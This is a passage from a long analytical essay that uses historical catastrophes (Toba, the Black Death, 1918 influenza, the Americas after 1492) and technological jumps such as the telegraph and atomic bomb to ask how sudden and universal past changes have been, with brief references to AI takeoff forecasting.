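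Archaeologists have also found evidence that people lived through the eruption. Smith, Jacobs and colleagues (2018), in *Humans Thrived in South Africa through the Toba Eruption*, identified microscopic Toba glass at two sites on the South African coast, where people stayed through both the eruption and the ice age that followed. University of Texas at Austin's *Surviving a Volcanic Supereruption May Have Facilitated Human Dispersal Out of Africa* describes a site in the Ethiopian lowlands where the glass lies in the middle of the layers that people left behind. The dry season there seems to have grown longer, and people ate more fish, which are easy to catch in shrinking waterholes. Clarkson, Harris and colleagues (2020), in *Human occupation of northern India spans the Toba super-eruption ~74,000 years ago*, reported that people also kept living much nearer the volcano.

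These three groups are unlikely to be lucky exceptions. If only one local group in twenty had survived, and archaeologists had chosen South Africa, Ethiopia and India without regard to the outcome, the chance of finding survivors in all three would be $(1/20)^3$, or 1 in 8,000. The real chance is higher because archaeologists prefer places with long records, which tend to be good places to live. Smith and colleagues partly credit the South African coast's rich food supply for survival there. Still, a worldwide near-extinction has become hard to defend.

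Toba may still have caused a local disaster. *Evidence from Buhais Rockshelter for human settlement in Arabia* describes a gap in the archaeological record of south-east Arabia between 80,000 and 60,000 years ago and suggests that Toba may have helped to wipe out the people there. The eruption falls within that gap, but the gap is 20,000 years long, so the dates are only weak evidence that Toba was responsible.

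### The Black Death

The Black Death was an epidemic of plague that crossed Europe between 1347 and about 1353. Historians' estimates of its death toll there range from about a third to 60% of the population. It also devastated the Middle East and North Africa, and scholars still debate how badly it hit China, India and sub-Saharan Africa. It never reached the Americas or Australia.

Some people had months of notice. In July 1348 the Archbishop of York warned of a great mortality that threatened England, and he ordered processions and prayers. The plague did not reach York until the following year. The warning helped little because nobody knew that a bacterium caused the disease or that fleas carried it. In 1377 the port of Ragusa, now Dubrovnik, took one of the first measures with a real chance of working when it began to isolate arrivals from infected places for a month. If we date the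 response from then, it took almost thirty years, while the epidemic took about six, so the speed ratio is about 0.2.

Researchers who study global catastrophes often reserve the term for events that kill at least a tenth of humanity within months or years, according to *No Place to Hide?* (Jehn, Rössler and colleagues, 2026). The Black Death may be the only event in recorded history to qualify. Europe had about a fifth of the world's people, so the deaths of half of them would alone be enough.

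But most of the old rules still worked for the survivors. They farmed the same land with the same tools, and the Church and most kingdoms remained in place. Higher wages after the plague seriously changed the balance between landlord and labourer, and English landowners tried to reverse the rise by law, but human life remained recognisable.

### The influenza of 1918

The 1918 influenza pandemic comes closest to a hard singularity when both speed and reach are considered. *Covid-19*, an article on pandemic insurance, cites a US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention estimate that about 500 million people caught the virus. The article calls this a third of the world's population, but it would be closer to 28% if the population was 1.8 billion.

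Estimates of the number of deaths vary much more, again as a share of 1.8 billion people.

| Source | Deaths worldwide | Share of humanity |
|---|---|---|
| *Spatial-temporal excess mortality patterns* | 20 to 50 million | 1.1% to 2.8% |
| Chandra | 25 to 100 million | 1.4% to 5.6% |

The lower range comes from *Spatial-temporal excess mortality patterns of the 1918–1919 influenza pandemic in Spain* and the wider one from Chandra (2013), in *Deaths Associated with Influenza Pandemic of 1918–19, Japan*. Chandra's work on Japan helps explain why the ranges are so wide. Estimates from death registers gave 257,000 to 481,000 deaths, or less than 1% of the population. Chandra instead used population counts for each prefecture and found about two million people missing, or 3.6% to 3.7% of the population, though that count may include some babies who were never born because of the pandemic. If Japan's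 registers could be wrong by a factor of four or more, figures for places with no working registers must be very rough.

The pandemic moved quickly. Gavrilova and Gavrilov (2020), in *Patterns of mortality during pandemic*, found that the first American cases, in March 1918, barely affected the overall death rate. Deaths peaked in October in both the United States and Italy. The mild outbreaks of spring and summer were a warning of sorts, but they looked like ordinary influenza. Most of Europe was also at war and censored news of the disease. The "Spanish" flu got its name because Spain did not censor the news.

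Medicine was far too slow to stop the pandemic. Researchers did not isolate a human influenza virus until 1933, and American civilians could not get a vaccine until 1945. The pandemic lasted about two years and the vaccine took 27, a ratio of about 0.07. Simpler measures could work in days if people had news of the disease and a way to close the border. In November 1918 a steamer from New Zealand brought the virus to Western Samoa, where about a fifth of the population died. The governor of nearby American Samoa, who had heard about the disease by radio, imposed a strict quarantine, and nobody there died of it.

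The 1918 flu pandemic was fast and poorly foreseen, but it infected roughly a third of humanity, well short of nine in ten. It was also shallow, because two years later people who had lost relatives were mostly living by the same rules as before.

### The Americas after 1492

The arrival of Europeans was a hard singularity for the people of the Americas. They had lived almost entirely apart from the rest of humanity for more than 10,000 years. During that time, smallpox, measles and several other infections had become established in the crowded populations of Europe, Asia and Africa, and nobody in the Americas had been exposed to them.

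Taíno society on Hispaniola, the island where Columbus founded the first colony, collapsed within a few years. Colonists forced the Taíno to mine gold and grow food, and violence and hunger killed many. In 1514 the Spanish counted fewer than 30,000 people. The first well-recorded smallpox epidemic came only in 1518, probably because the voyage was so long that an outbreak on board would usually run out of people to infect before the ship reached land.

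Smallpox then spread quickly, reaching the Aztec capital, Tenochtitlan, in the autumn of 1520 and killing the new emperor within weeks. The city fell to the Spaniards and their local allies in August 1521, less than two and a half years after Hernán Cortés landed. Further epidemics in 1545 and 1576 may have killed even more people in Mexico. In the Andes, the Inca emperor Huayna Capac died in the 1520s, several years before the Spanish conquest. Some chroniclers describe an illness like smallpox, though historians dispute the diagnosis. His death set off a civil war between two of his sons, which was just ending when Francisco Pizarro arrived.

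If the chroniclers were right, smallpox spread ahead of the conquerors, and the runners, traders and refugees who brought news of it could also bring the infection, so a town might have had no warning at all. Even if the news arrived first, it wouldn't have helped much, since nobody knew how to treat the disease. A Spanish expedition brought the vaccine to the mainland in 1804, almost three centuries after smallpox arrived.

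Koch and colleagues (2019) combined 119 published regional estimates and estimated that about 60 million people lived in the Americas in 1492 and that the population fell by 90% over the next century. That would leave about 6 million people and mean that roughly a tenth of humanity died.

These figures are much less certain than they look. Koch and colleagues give a range of 45 to 78 million for the original population and 87% to 92% for the loss, but these are interquartile ranges, which cover only the middle half of the estimates. Earlier scholars proposed totals from about 8 million to more than 100 million. Estimates for Hispaniola alone run from under 100,000 to 8 million, and geneticists who studied ancient Caribbean DNA favour the low end.

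One reason for the spread is that nobody counted the population before the epidemics. Historians often have to start from later colonial records and work backwards. If $N_1$ people remained and a share $m$ had died, the original population was

$$N_0 = \frac{N_1}{1-m}.$$

Ignoring births, 6 million survivors imply an original population of 30 million if 80% died, 60 million if 90% died, and 120 million if 95% died. Small differences in estimated mortality therefore produce large differences in the estimated starting population, and averaging many estimates doesn't help if they all share the same mistake. The finding that most people died is much more reliable than any particular total, because estimates of the percentage who died vary far less.

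Scholars also disagree about why so many died. According to the "virgin soil" account, people had no immunity, so contact of any kind would have been disastrous. The historian David Jones has argued that this gives too little weight to hunger, forced labour and displacement, which made infections deadlier and prevented populations from recovering between epidemics. The collapse of Taíno society before the first recorded smallpox supports his argument. But epidemics also killed huge numbers of people in places that colonists did not yet control. It seems likely that disease caused most of the deaths and that conquest made the losses much larger and more lasting.

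Large animals have had similar experiences with humans. When Polynesians settled New Zealand in the thirteenth century, it had nine species of moa, flightless birds with no predators on the ground. All nine were extinct within about two hundred years. Australia and the Americas also lost most of their large animals after people arrived, although climate's role is still disputed. Africa lost fewer, perhaps because its animals had lived alongside humans from the start.

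The ratio for the Americas in the table below compares a century of population loss with the 286 years between the first smallpox epidemic and the vaccine.

| Event | Depth | Reach | Speed ratio | Usable warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crash 930,000 years ago | Unknown | Disputed | Unknown | None |
| Toba | Mild in most places | Probably worldwide | Well below 1 | None |
| Black Death | Serious | Perhaps a quarter of humanity | 0.2 | Almost none |
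| Influenza of 1918 | Mild | About a third | 0.07 | Little, except on some islands |
| Americas after 1492 | Extreme | About one person in eight | 0.35 | Almost none |

The deepest hard breaks came when an outside force reached an isolated group. The whole species would be in the Taíno's position only if the force were new to everyone. A virus that jumps from animals to people can be new to everyone, and the 1918 flu virus probably came from birds.

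### What has protected the species

Three things have kept even very bad disasters from reaching everybody.

The first is that people live in many different places. A drought that ruins a savanna may leave a coast with plenty of shellfish, and an eruption doesn't cool the whole world equally. *Impact of the Tambora volcanic eruption of 1815 on islands* looked at the aftermath of an Indonesian eruption that gave much of Europe and North America a "year without a summer". Nearly all of the 31 large islands in the study were affected, but less than continental areas at the same latitude, and islands in the Southern Hemisphere had some of the smallest changes.

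For most of history, people also ate what grew nearby. That made local famines common and a worldwide famine almost impossible, since a failed wheat harvest in France had no effect on rice farmers in Java.

Finally, people differ in their immunity. The autumn wave of the 1918 flu largely spared the elderly in North America and Europe, probably because many of them had caught a similar virus when they were young. A few people also carry a mutation that makes them highly resistant to the most common form of HIV, even though the mutation arose before that virus existed in humans. A disease would have to overcome all of these differences to kill everyone.

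The protection works only if regions fail separately. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a disaster has a 10% chance of destroying each of ten regions. If the regions are independent, the chance of losing all ten is $0.1^{10}$, or one in ten billion. Now suppose they all rely on one supply network, and the disaster has a 1% chance of destroying the network and every region with it. The chance of losing all ten is then about 1%, a hundred million times higher.

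The best reason to doubt that the past is a good guide is that people now travel faster and rely more on trade. Smallpox took 26 years to follow Columbus across the Atlantic because the crossing took weeks. An infected passenger can now reach almost any large city in a day or two, before feeling ill. Many countries also depend on imported grain, fuel or fertiliser for their food, and Jehn and colleagues describe how a long failure of the electricity grid could stop farms, storage and transport at the same time. They reviewed the literature on nuclear war, eruptions, pandemics, cyberattacks and other threats, and concluded that no place on Earth is resilient against all of them. Australia did best across the widest range of threats, but even it would need trade.

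Connection also has benefits. Trade lets a country with a failed harvest buy food from one with a good harvest, which is how many places escaped local famine. Travel has exposed most people to a shared set of diseases, so few populations are now as vulnerable as those of the Americas were in 1492. News of an outbreak can cross the world in seconds, far ahead of any traveller, although governments sometimes ignore it, as many did with COVID-19. On balance, connection has probably made small disasters less deadly but the largest ones more likely to reach everyone.

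### Could the whole planet tip at once?

Ecologists have had a similar argument about whether the whole living world has a tipping point, a threshold beyond which a system changes abruptly and perhaps irreversibly. A clear lake, for example, can suddenly fill with algae. If the whole living world had such a threshold, separate continents would offer little protection.

The ecologist Barry Brook and several colleagues argued in 2013 that such a planetary tipping point is improbable. Brook and Bradshaw explain in *Worrying about global tipping points distracts from real planetary threats* that ecosystems everywhere might tip together if they all responded alike to the same pressure, or if strong connections carried the effects rapidly between continents. Brook thinks neither is likely. Oceans and mountains limit the movement of plants and animals, and the same warming affects a rainforest and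 a grassland differently. Local systems therefore tip at different times, and the global total changes smoothly. By Brook's account, people have already pushed as much as four-fifths of the biosphere through such local shifts over centuries and millennia.

Terry Hughes and colleagues replied in the same journal that life on Earth has gone through abrupt global changes before, and that nobody yet understands how regional shifts spread. They also pointed out that human travel and trade are making continents less isolated from one another. This is a fair objection to Brook's argument about connections, but it doesn't address his point that ecosystems respond differently.

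The climate is a better candidate than the living world because everyone shares the same atmosphere. Armstrong McKay and colleagues (2022) reviewed the evidence for tipping points in ice sheets, ocean currents and other parts of the climate system, and Kemp and colleagues (2022) called the worst outcomes of climate change "dangerously unexplored". Most of these changes would take decades to millennia. One possible exception is the breakup of low clouds over the oceans. In a model by Schneider and colleagues (2019), this happens once carbon dioxide reaches about 1,300 parts per million, and it adds about 8°C of warming. The modellers stress that this is very uncertain. The concentration today is about 430 parts per million and rises by about 3 a year, so at that rate it would take nearly 300 years to reach 1,300.

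## Why do sudden inventions rarely become sudden changes for everyone?

Even the largest jumps in technology have usually taken years or decades to reach most people. Inventions are still a promising place to look for a hard singularity, because an invention can outdo everything before it on the first day it works, and its makers may have kept it secret until then.

### How often does technology jump?

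The most thorough search for such jumps is AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015), last substantially updated in 2020. AI Impacts is a research group that wanted to know how likely a sudden leap in AI would be, and it used older technologies as a baseline. Its researchers collected inventions that somebody suspected of causing a jump. For each one they chose something measurable, such as the pounds of cotton one person could clean in a day, and gathered what records they could find. Then they extended the earlier trend and compared it with what happened. If the trend was a straight line, the size of the jump is

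$$\text{jump in years} = \frac{\text{new record} - \text{last record}}{\text{earlier progress per year}} - \text{years since the last record}.$$

Before the first transatlantic telegraph cable in 1858, the fastest way to send a message from New York to London was by ship, at about 14 knots. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in transatlantic message speed* uses a message of 140 characters, or about 24 words. The cable took about 16 hours to carry 98 words from Queen Victoria, so 24 words would have taken about four hours. Over roughly 1,700 nautical miles, that is a speed of 425 knots. If ships had been gaining 0.2 knots a year, the jump was equal to (425 − 14)/0.2, or 2,055, years of progress at that rate, less the year or two since the last record.

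AI Impacts used its own data and got 2,085 years. The figures are close partly by luck, because the answer depends heavily on the earlier trend. If ships had been gaining 0.3 knots a year, the same cable would have been only 1,370 years ahead of the trend.

AI Impacts calls a jump large if it equals at least a century of earlier progress, and robust if the new point lies clearly outside any plausible extension of the trend. Grace (2020), in *Discontinuous progress in history*, lists ten events that caused jumps of both kinds. (The post gives the number of trends as 37 in one place and 38 in another. The study's percentages use 38.)

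| Event | Measure | Jump in years | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pyramid of Djoser, about 2650 BC | Height of structures | Over 1,000 | Taller pyramids within a century, then no new record until 1311 |
| *Great Eastern*, 1850s | Size of ships | About 400 | The ship lost money, and nobody built a larger one for about forty years |
| First Atlantic telegraph, 1858 | Speed of a short message | 2,085 | The cable failed after six weeks |
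| Second Atlantic telegraph, 1866 | Speed of a short message | 1,335 | Lasting service began |
| Paris Gun, 1918 | Altitude | 227 | The gun frightened Parisians but had little military value |
| First non-stop Atlantic flight, 1919 | Speed of crossing | 351 | Regular passenger service by aeroplane began in 1939 |
| George Washington Bridge, 1931 | Length of span | Over 100 | New York gained a very busy bridge |
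| Atomic bomb, 1945 | Explosive power by weight | About 7,000 | Four years passed before a second country had one |
| Intercontinental missile, 1957 | Speed of a weapon across the Atlantic | About 500 | Moscow and New York came within half an hour of each other |
| A ceramic superconductor, 1987 | Highest working temperature | 140 | Most hospital scanners still use older materials |

None of these events changed daily life for most of humanity within five years, although the bomb changed war and diplomacy at once. Even the working telegraph was a luxury at first. In 1866 a twenty-word message cost £20, more than an English farm labourer earned in six months.

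Twelve of the 38 trends, or 32%, contained a large and robust jump. The researchers looked where they expected to find jumps, so AI Impacts treats the figure as a loose upper bound on the rate for technology in general.

The forecaster Nuño Sempere, who had suggested cases to AI Impacts, tried to avoid this bias by taking 50 technologies from a general list on Wikipedia. He read briefly about each and judged that 19 had jumped, 13 might have and 18 probably hadn't. He called 12 of the jumps big, which is 24% of the 50 technologies. He guessed that about a third of those 12 would pass the stricter AI Impacts tests, which would lower the rate to 8%.

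Sempere's list is fairer but his judgments are looser, and he worried that his interest in jumps would make him see too many. There is some evidence that it did. Of the eight technologies on his list that AI Impacts had also studied, he marked seven as plausible big jumps, whereas AI Impacts found jumps in only three. His entries also vary in breadth, from condoms to the whole of robotics, and a broad field has more chances to contain a jump. A rate of around one technology in ten seems reasonable, but it could easily be wrong by a factor of two.

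### Choosing what to measure

The telegraph's jump of two thousand years depends on the length of the message. Grace points out that a ship would have delivered any message longer than about 1,400 words sooner than the 1858 cable. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in telecommunications performance* (2020) instead multiplies how much information a system can carry by how far the system can send it. On that measure, telecommunications made no jump of even ten years between 1840 and 2015.

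Fitting a different curve can have the same effect. The *Great Eastern* weighed about five times as much as any earlier ship, which puts it about 400 years ahead of an exponential trend. But British warships had been growing along a steeper curve that headed towards infinity in the late 1860s, and the *Great Eastern* was only 11 to 13 years ahead of that curve.

Researchers can therefore often find either a jump or a smooth line, depending on the measure they choose, so it helps to ask whether the measure matters to anyone. AI Impacts separated measures of a product's features, such as the size of a ship, from measures of performance closer to the product's purpose, such as how much cotton a gin cleans in a day. The 16 trends in features averaged two large jumps each, while the six in performance had none. The groups are small and sorting the trends took judgment, but the difference is big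 enough to take seriously.

A smooth trend can still have serious consequences. Printing caused no jump in European book production that stands out from the noise in the records, but it shortened the doubling time from 104 years to 43. Over the following centuries, that faster growth mattered far more than the height of any pyramid.

Sharp changes in the rate of progress also tend to coincide with jumps. Fifteen of the trends had at least one such change, and in fourteen of those at least one coincided with a jump. Grace calls this a quick observation that needs checking. If it holds, people who have just seen a jump should expect faster progress, and the first model of a new device may be a poor guide to how much the device will change.

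### The atomic bomb

Of the ten events, the atomic bomb had by far the gravest consequences and the largest jump among those with a stated size. Over roughly a thousand years, the amount of TNT needed to match one kilogram of the best explosive rose from about 0.5 to 2 kilograms. For the first nuclear weapons, it was about 4,500 kilograms. AI Impacts' *Effect of nuclear weapons on historic trends in explosives* puts the jump at about 7,000 years of progress at the earlier rate, and at more than 3,000 under other assumptions about the trend.

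A few people saw the atomic bomb coming. According to OSTI's *Leo Szilard*, a US government account, the Hungarian physicist Leo Szilard was crossing a London street in September 1933 when he thought of a nuclear chain reaction. If one neutron could make an atom release two, those two could lead to four, and so on. After 80 doublings there would be about $2^{80} \approx 10^{24}$ neutrons, roughly one for every atom in half a kilogram of uranium. In a bomb each doubling takes about a hundred-millionth of a second, so all 80 take less than a millionth of a second.

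Szilard didn't know which element would behave like this. He applied for a patent in 1934, persuaded the British government to keep it secret, and proposed that physicists share dangerous results only with trusted laboratories. Weart describes the cool response in *Scientists with a secret*. Leading British physicists thought the chain reaction wouldn't work, and they were right about the versions Szilard had in mind. Late in 1938, after more failed experiments, he gave up and wrote to the Admiralty to withdraw the patent. That December, chemists in Berlin discovered that a neutron can split a uranium atom.

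The chain reaction became an easy idea to think of once the news of fission was out. Ord (2022), in *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb*, notes that only two people are known to have thought of it in the previous six years. Three more physicists thought of it within about a week of the news.

Szilard tried again to arrange a pact of silence, and this time nearly succeeded. Journals and laboratories in the United States and Britain were willing to withhold results, but a team in Paris under Frédéric Joliot-Curie doubted that everyone would keep quiet. In April 1939 the team published evidence that fission released enough neutrons for a chain reaction, and within weeks scientists had alerted the British and German governments. MIRI's *New report* (2015), which summarises Katja Grace's study of Szilard, concludes that his efforts at secrecy probably slowed the German project, though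 Germany was far behind for other reasons too.

Newspapers were discussing uranium explosions by the spring of 1939, so in a sense the whole world had six years' warning of the atomic bomb. Hardly anyone could use that warning, because experts didn't expect a bomb soon. The Danish physicist Niels Bohr doubted that fission could cause a devastating explosion. In May 1939 a French physicist estimated the critical mass, the smallest amount that would sustain an explosion, at 44 tons.

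Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls, two refugees in Britain, estimated that a bomb would need only about a pound of uranium-235, a rare form that makes up 0.7% of natural uranium. The estimate was too low, but an aircraft could still carry such a bomb. In *Frisch-Peierls Memorandum, March 1940*, Frisch and Peierls (1940) warned the British government that no shelter would work on a large scale and that the best defence was the threat of a similar bomb. They argued that preparing the uranium would take several months at best, so a country that waited until Germany was known to have the bomb would start too late. According to the American Nuclear Society's *The Frisch-Peierls memorandum*, the British government set up a committee to study the idea and barred both men from it because they were refugees, though they served as consultants.

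American physicists began to censor themselves in mid-1940, before their government took much interest. According to Ord, Soviet scientists guessed that the United States was working on an atomic bomb when well-known physicists stopped publishing in journals. Ordinary people had no such clue, and even Harry Truman learned the details only in April 1945, after he became president.

Six and a half years passed between the discovery of fission and the first bomb. The United States spent three of those years on a small, badly run effort and the last three on the Manhattan Project, which employed about 125,000 people at its peak. Only weeks separated the first test from the first use in war (Park 2023, *How Have Nuclear Weapons Evolved Since Oppenheimer and the Trinity Test?*). The United States tested the bomb on 16 July 1945, then bombed Hiroshima on 6 August and Nagasaki three days later. In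 late July, the Allies had demanded Japan's surrender without mentioning a new kind of weapon.

### Did July 1945 come close to a hard singularity?

In 1942 the physicist Edward Teller asked whether a nuclear explosion might ignite the atmosphere and kill everyone on Earth, which would have been a hard singularity on every test. Other physicists calculated that too much heat would escape for the fire to sustain itself. A report that Teller co-wrote in 1946 reached the same conclusion with a wide margin of safety, though it also recommended further work. The small group of people who considered the danger told almost nobody else.

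The atomic bombings of Hiroshima and Nagasaki were sudden and came without usable warning, but they reached few of the world's people. By the end of 1945 they had killed about 140,000 people in Hiroshima and perhaps 85,000 in Nagasaki, together about one person in ten thousand worldwide.

The United States could not have gone much further at that point, because it had almost no more bombs. AI Impacts cites a count of nine built by the Bikini Atoll tests in the summer of 1946. Five had exploded, leaving four. At Hiroshima's death toll per bomb, killing nine-tenths of the world's 2.3 billion people would have taken about 15,000 bombs. Even that assumes each bomb would hit an intact city, and most people in 1945 lived in villages. *Estimated explosive power of nuclear weapons deliverable in first strike* (Our World in Data, 2026) gives the yields of the two bombs dropped on Japan as 0.015 and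 0.021 megatons. Megaton-range weapons came only with fusion bombs, in the 1950s.

The United States had about 300 nuclear warheads in 1950 and more than 18,000 in 1960, many of them far more powerful than the first bombs. The Soviet Union tested a fission bomb in 1949 and had intercontinental missiles in service by about 1960. If these arsenals could threaten most people by 1960, the change took about fifteen years from the first bomb in 1945.

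People's response was slower than the build-up. The treaty meant to stop the spread of nuclear weapons opened for signature in 1968, and the first agreement to eliminate a whole class of them came in 1987. The speed ratio is 15/23 (about 0.65) using the first date and 15/42 (about 0.36) using the second, so the build-up was hard in terms of speed.

The largest danger, nuclear winter, also went unnoticed for most of that time. In a nuclear winter, smoke blocks sunlight and crops fail. *Nuclear war as a global catastrophic risk* explains that after a war against many cities, this may kill more people worldwide than blast and radiation, though the estimates are very uncertain. Scientists first described the effect in the early 1980s, about twenty years after the arsenals had become large enough to cause it. In 2022 a team led by the climate scientist Lili Xia estimated that more than five billion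 people could starve after a full-scale war between the United States and Russia.

July 1945 was not very close to a hard singularity for the species, because atomic bombs needed uranium-235 or plutonium, which factories made slowly. The early 1960s were closer. By then a nuclear war could have brought extreme change to nearly everyone with about half an hour's notice. No effective control was in place, and the change didn't happen because nobody started the war.

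### Worse versions usually come first

The bomb is an unusual case. Most inventions arrive more gently, though the reasons for this have exceptions. The AI researcher Paul Christiano described one of these reasons in general terms in 2018. If many people are trying to make something, and a slightly worse version would be easier to make and almost as useful, somebody will probably make the worse version first. The world then has some practice with it before the good version arrives.

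The steam engine was slow to spread. Thomas Newcomen's engine of 1712 burned so much fuel that it was worth running mainly at coal mines, where fuel cost almost nothing. James Watt's much more efficient engine did not go into commercial use until more than sixty years later.

The argument fails when the worse version is useless. An aeroplane that can fly only nine-tenths of the way across the Atlantic is no help to a passenger. The first Wright aeroplane, in 1903, flew at about 30 miles an hour, roughly the record for an ocean liner in 1909. If it could have crossed the Atlantic, it would have been only about six years ahead of the ships. Instead, planes got faster for sixteen years before one had the range to cross, in 1919. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in transatlantic passenger travel* finds only two jumps in passenger speed equal to more than a century of progress at the earlier rate,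 and the 1919 flight is one of them.

For missiles, simple physics sets the threshold. On a flat Earth without air, a projectile launched at 45 degrees to cover a distance $R$ has an average speed over the ground of

$$v = \sqrt{\frac{gR}{2}},$$

where $g$ is the acceleration due to gravity. For a crossing of 1,600 miles this comes to about 3,550 metres a second, or 6,900 knots. The fastest aircraft to have crossed by 1945 managed 288. So the first missile to get across at all had to beat that record more than twentyfold, however gradually rockets improved. But as Grace points out, anyone who followed the progress of rockets could have predicted this.

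Nuclear weapons had a threshold too. According to Grace (2015), in *What's up with nuclear weapons?*, nuclear fuel typically stores about a hundred thousand times as much energy per kilogram as chemical fuel, with a wide gap between the two. Grace argues that even a very inefficient nuclear bomb couldn't have wasted most of that energy and exploded like TNT, because without a critical mass there is no chain reaction and so no explosion.

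A reader disagrees in a comment below the post. Impure plutonium can produce a "fizzle", a weak explosion that blows the bomb apart early, and the United States later built a nuclear weapon with the explosive force of only ten tons of TNT. But it isn't clear that a weak bomb would have been easier to make in 1945, when the fuel was the expensive part. If a weak bomb wasn't easier, nobody had a reason to make one first.

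### People already work on what they care about

If a measure of performance matters to many people, they have probably been improving it for years and have used up the easy gains. Grace (2015), in *Were nuclear weapons cost-effective explosives?*, describes how this could keep progress smooth. If every possible project gets a little cheaper each year, a project that is a wonderful bargain this year was a fairly good one last year, so somebody would already have done it. New technology might then be suddenly powerful, but only at great expense.

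The nuclear bomb seems to fit this pattern. It was the greatest jump in the history of explosives, but at first it may not have improved explosive power per dollar. AI Impacts estimates that an early bomb cost about $17,000 in 2014 dollars for each ton of TNT it replaced, or $111,000 including development. TNT itself cost about $10,500 a ton in 1920.

The comparison is rough, and it probably makes TNT look cheaper than it was. It leaves out the casings of ordinary bombs and, more importantly, the hundreds of aircraft and crews needed to drop them, whereas one plane could deliver a nuclear bomb. A general who cared about the cost of destroying a city might well have seen a large jump.

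Penicillin is a cleaner example. It worked well against syphilis, yet AI Impacts found no jump of even ten years in American deaths from the disease. Doctors already had an arsenic-based drug that was about as effective when patients took it, and penicillin's great advantage was that it was much less unpleasant. (Syphilis is only one disease, of course, and penicillin may have done more for others.)

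This protection depends on people knowing which inventions to pursue. No government in 1930 had considered building an atomic bomb and rejected it as too expensive. As Grace observes, most physicists still thought one was impossible a few years before the first exploded. By the time they changed their minds, the bomb was already worth a noticeable share of the American economy. A discovery in basic science can reveal an invention that is already well worth its cost, even though nobody had been gradually working toward it.

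### Factories, skills and laws

Most inventions are useless on their own. A car needs roads, fuel stations, mechanics, drivers and rules about who gives way. Electricity took decades to spread through American factories, as the economist Paul David described in 1990. The country's first power stations opened in the early 1880s, but in 1900 electric motors supplied less than 5% of the mechanical power in its factories, and they didn't reach half until about 1920. At first many owners replaced the steam engine with one large motor that turned the same shafts and belts. The big gains came when they gave each machine its own motor and rearranged the factory around the flow of work, which often required a new building.

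A little arithmetic explains why one brilliant part does so little by itself. Suppose an invention makes a share $p$ of some job $k$ times faster and leaves the rest alone. The whole job then goes faster by a factor of

$$\frac{1}{(1-p) + p/k}.$$

If weaving takes 30% of the work of making a shirt, a loom ten times faster speeds up shirtmaking by a factor of 1/(0.7 + 0.03), or about 1.37. An infinitely fast loom raises that only to 1.43. Any further gain has to come from improving spinning, cutting and sewing.

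The Manhattan Project had the same problem on an enormous scale. Frisch and Peierls had worked out the essential idea of the atomic bomb by early 1940, but producing one took five more years and some of the largest factories in the world. Ord divides the work into "insight", which a few gifted people can supply quickly, and "grind", which takes money and labour. Scientific work accounted for only 8% of the project's cost, while 60% went to the site that mainly separated uranium.

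Sometimes everything an invention needs is already in place. When Wilhelm Röntgen announced X-rays at the end of 1895, physics laboratories in many countries owned the glass tubes that produced them. Within weeks, doctors were using X-rays to look for broken bones and lost needles.

### Adoption takes time

Even an invention that works and has everything it needs takes time to reach people. The economists Diego Comin and Bart Hobijn measured this delay in 2010 with data on 15 technologies in 166 countries from 1820 to 2003. They could seldom observe when a country first used a technology, so they inferred the date from how its use grew over time. Use tends to grow fast at first and then more slowly, so a country where it is still growing fast probably started late.

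The average gap between a technology's invention and its adoption in a country was 45 years. Countries adopted newer technologies sooner. Steamships and motor ships took more than a century on average, while personal computers and the internet took less than twenty years.

These figures understate how long it takes to reach most people, because a country counts as an adopter long before most of its citizens have the technology. Comin and Martí Mestieri later found that poor countries had been adopting technologies with a shrinking delay behind rich ones, but falling further behind in how much they used them. Smartphones spread about as fast as any costly object ever has. Yet in 2023, sixteen years after the first iPhone, just over half of the world's people owned one, still well short of nine in ten.

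The lags could shrink much further. If adoption follows the usual S-shaped curve, the time to go from 1% of people to 90% is

$$T = \frac{\ln 891}{r} \approx \frac{6.8}{r},$$

where $r$ is the early growth rate. That is about ten times the early doubling time. If users double every year, the spread takes about ten years, and if they double every month, it takes about ten months. Nothing in the formula sets a minimum. The minimum comes from how quickly people hear about something, save up for it, learn to use it and wear out what they had before.

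Software updates show what happens when those steps are missing. On 19 July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent a faulty update to its customers' computers. It withdrew the update 78 minutes later, but about 8.5 million machines had already crashed, and airlines around the world cancelled thousands of flights. Customers didn't have to decide to adopt the update, because they had agreed to automatic updates in advance. The event was shallow and affected fewer than 1% of Windows computers, but it was fast by human standards, and the people it stranded had no warning.

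### People resist what harms them

The machine-breakers of 1811 lost, but people who resist a change can slow it without stopping it. A French chemist invented margarine in 1869. American dairy farmers soon saw it as a threat, and in 1886 they got Congress to tax it. Several states also banned makers from colouring it yellow. The federal tax lasted until 1950, and Americans did not eat more margarine than butter until the late 1950s, nearly ninety years after the invention.

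People can resist a change in this way only if they know about it and have some power over it. The citizens of Hiroshima had neither, but some of the bomb's makers did know about it. In July 1945, Szilard and 69 others on the project signed a petition asking Truman not to use the bomb until Japan had heard the surrender terms and had a chance to accept them. Ord reports that the petition went through an official who opposed it and never reached the president. Secrecy had limited the number of people who could object, and the few who did had to go through the people they were trying to stop.

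Rivalry weakens resistance too. Many scientists who disliked the bomb worked on it anyway because they feared that Germany would build one first. Dairy farmers had a much easier time opposing margarine in Congress because it had no military use.

### Which of these depend on human speed?

Adopting an invention, resisting it, developing new skills and passing new laws all depend almost entirely on people learning, deciding, buying and arguing, which takes time. A process that could spread without anyone's decision would avoid all these delays, as smallpox did.

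The tendency for worse versions to come first has little to do with human speed, but it is less reassuring than it looks because it concerns only the order of events, not how long they take. Suppose an invention improves in small steps through a hundred versions. People would have a century to get used to it if each version took a year, but only about four days if each took an hour, which is close to the hundred hours that Vinge allowed for a hard takeoff. Competition for the measures people care about can likewise make each step small without making it slow.

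How fast things can be built depends partly on physics. Concrete has to set, and a separation plant can process only so much uranium in a day, however clever its designers are. These limits would slow even an advanced AI that could think much faster than people, as some forecasters expect.

But some physical delays could have been shorter, because people often choose the wrong approach first. The Manhattan Project gave up on centrifuges for separating uranium and used far more expensive methods. After the war, small teams made centrifuges work with fairly minor changes, and Ord reports that they were about fifty times more efficient. He thinks they could have worked during the war if the engineers had reconsidered the basic design instead of adjusting the one they had. Germany's reactor programme wrongly rejected graphite because of a bad measurement and never corrected the mistake. A faster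 thinker in 1942 would still have needed a plant and a reactor, but it might have managed with a much smaller plant and might have repeated the graphite measurement.

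## Does accelerating growth lead to a sudden break?

Individual inventions usually take decades to reach most people, but together they have made the human population and economy grow faster and faster. If this acceleration went on long enough, growth would become too fast for anyone to respond to, even if no single technology advanced suddenly.

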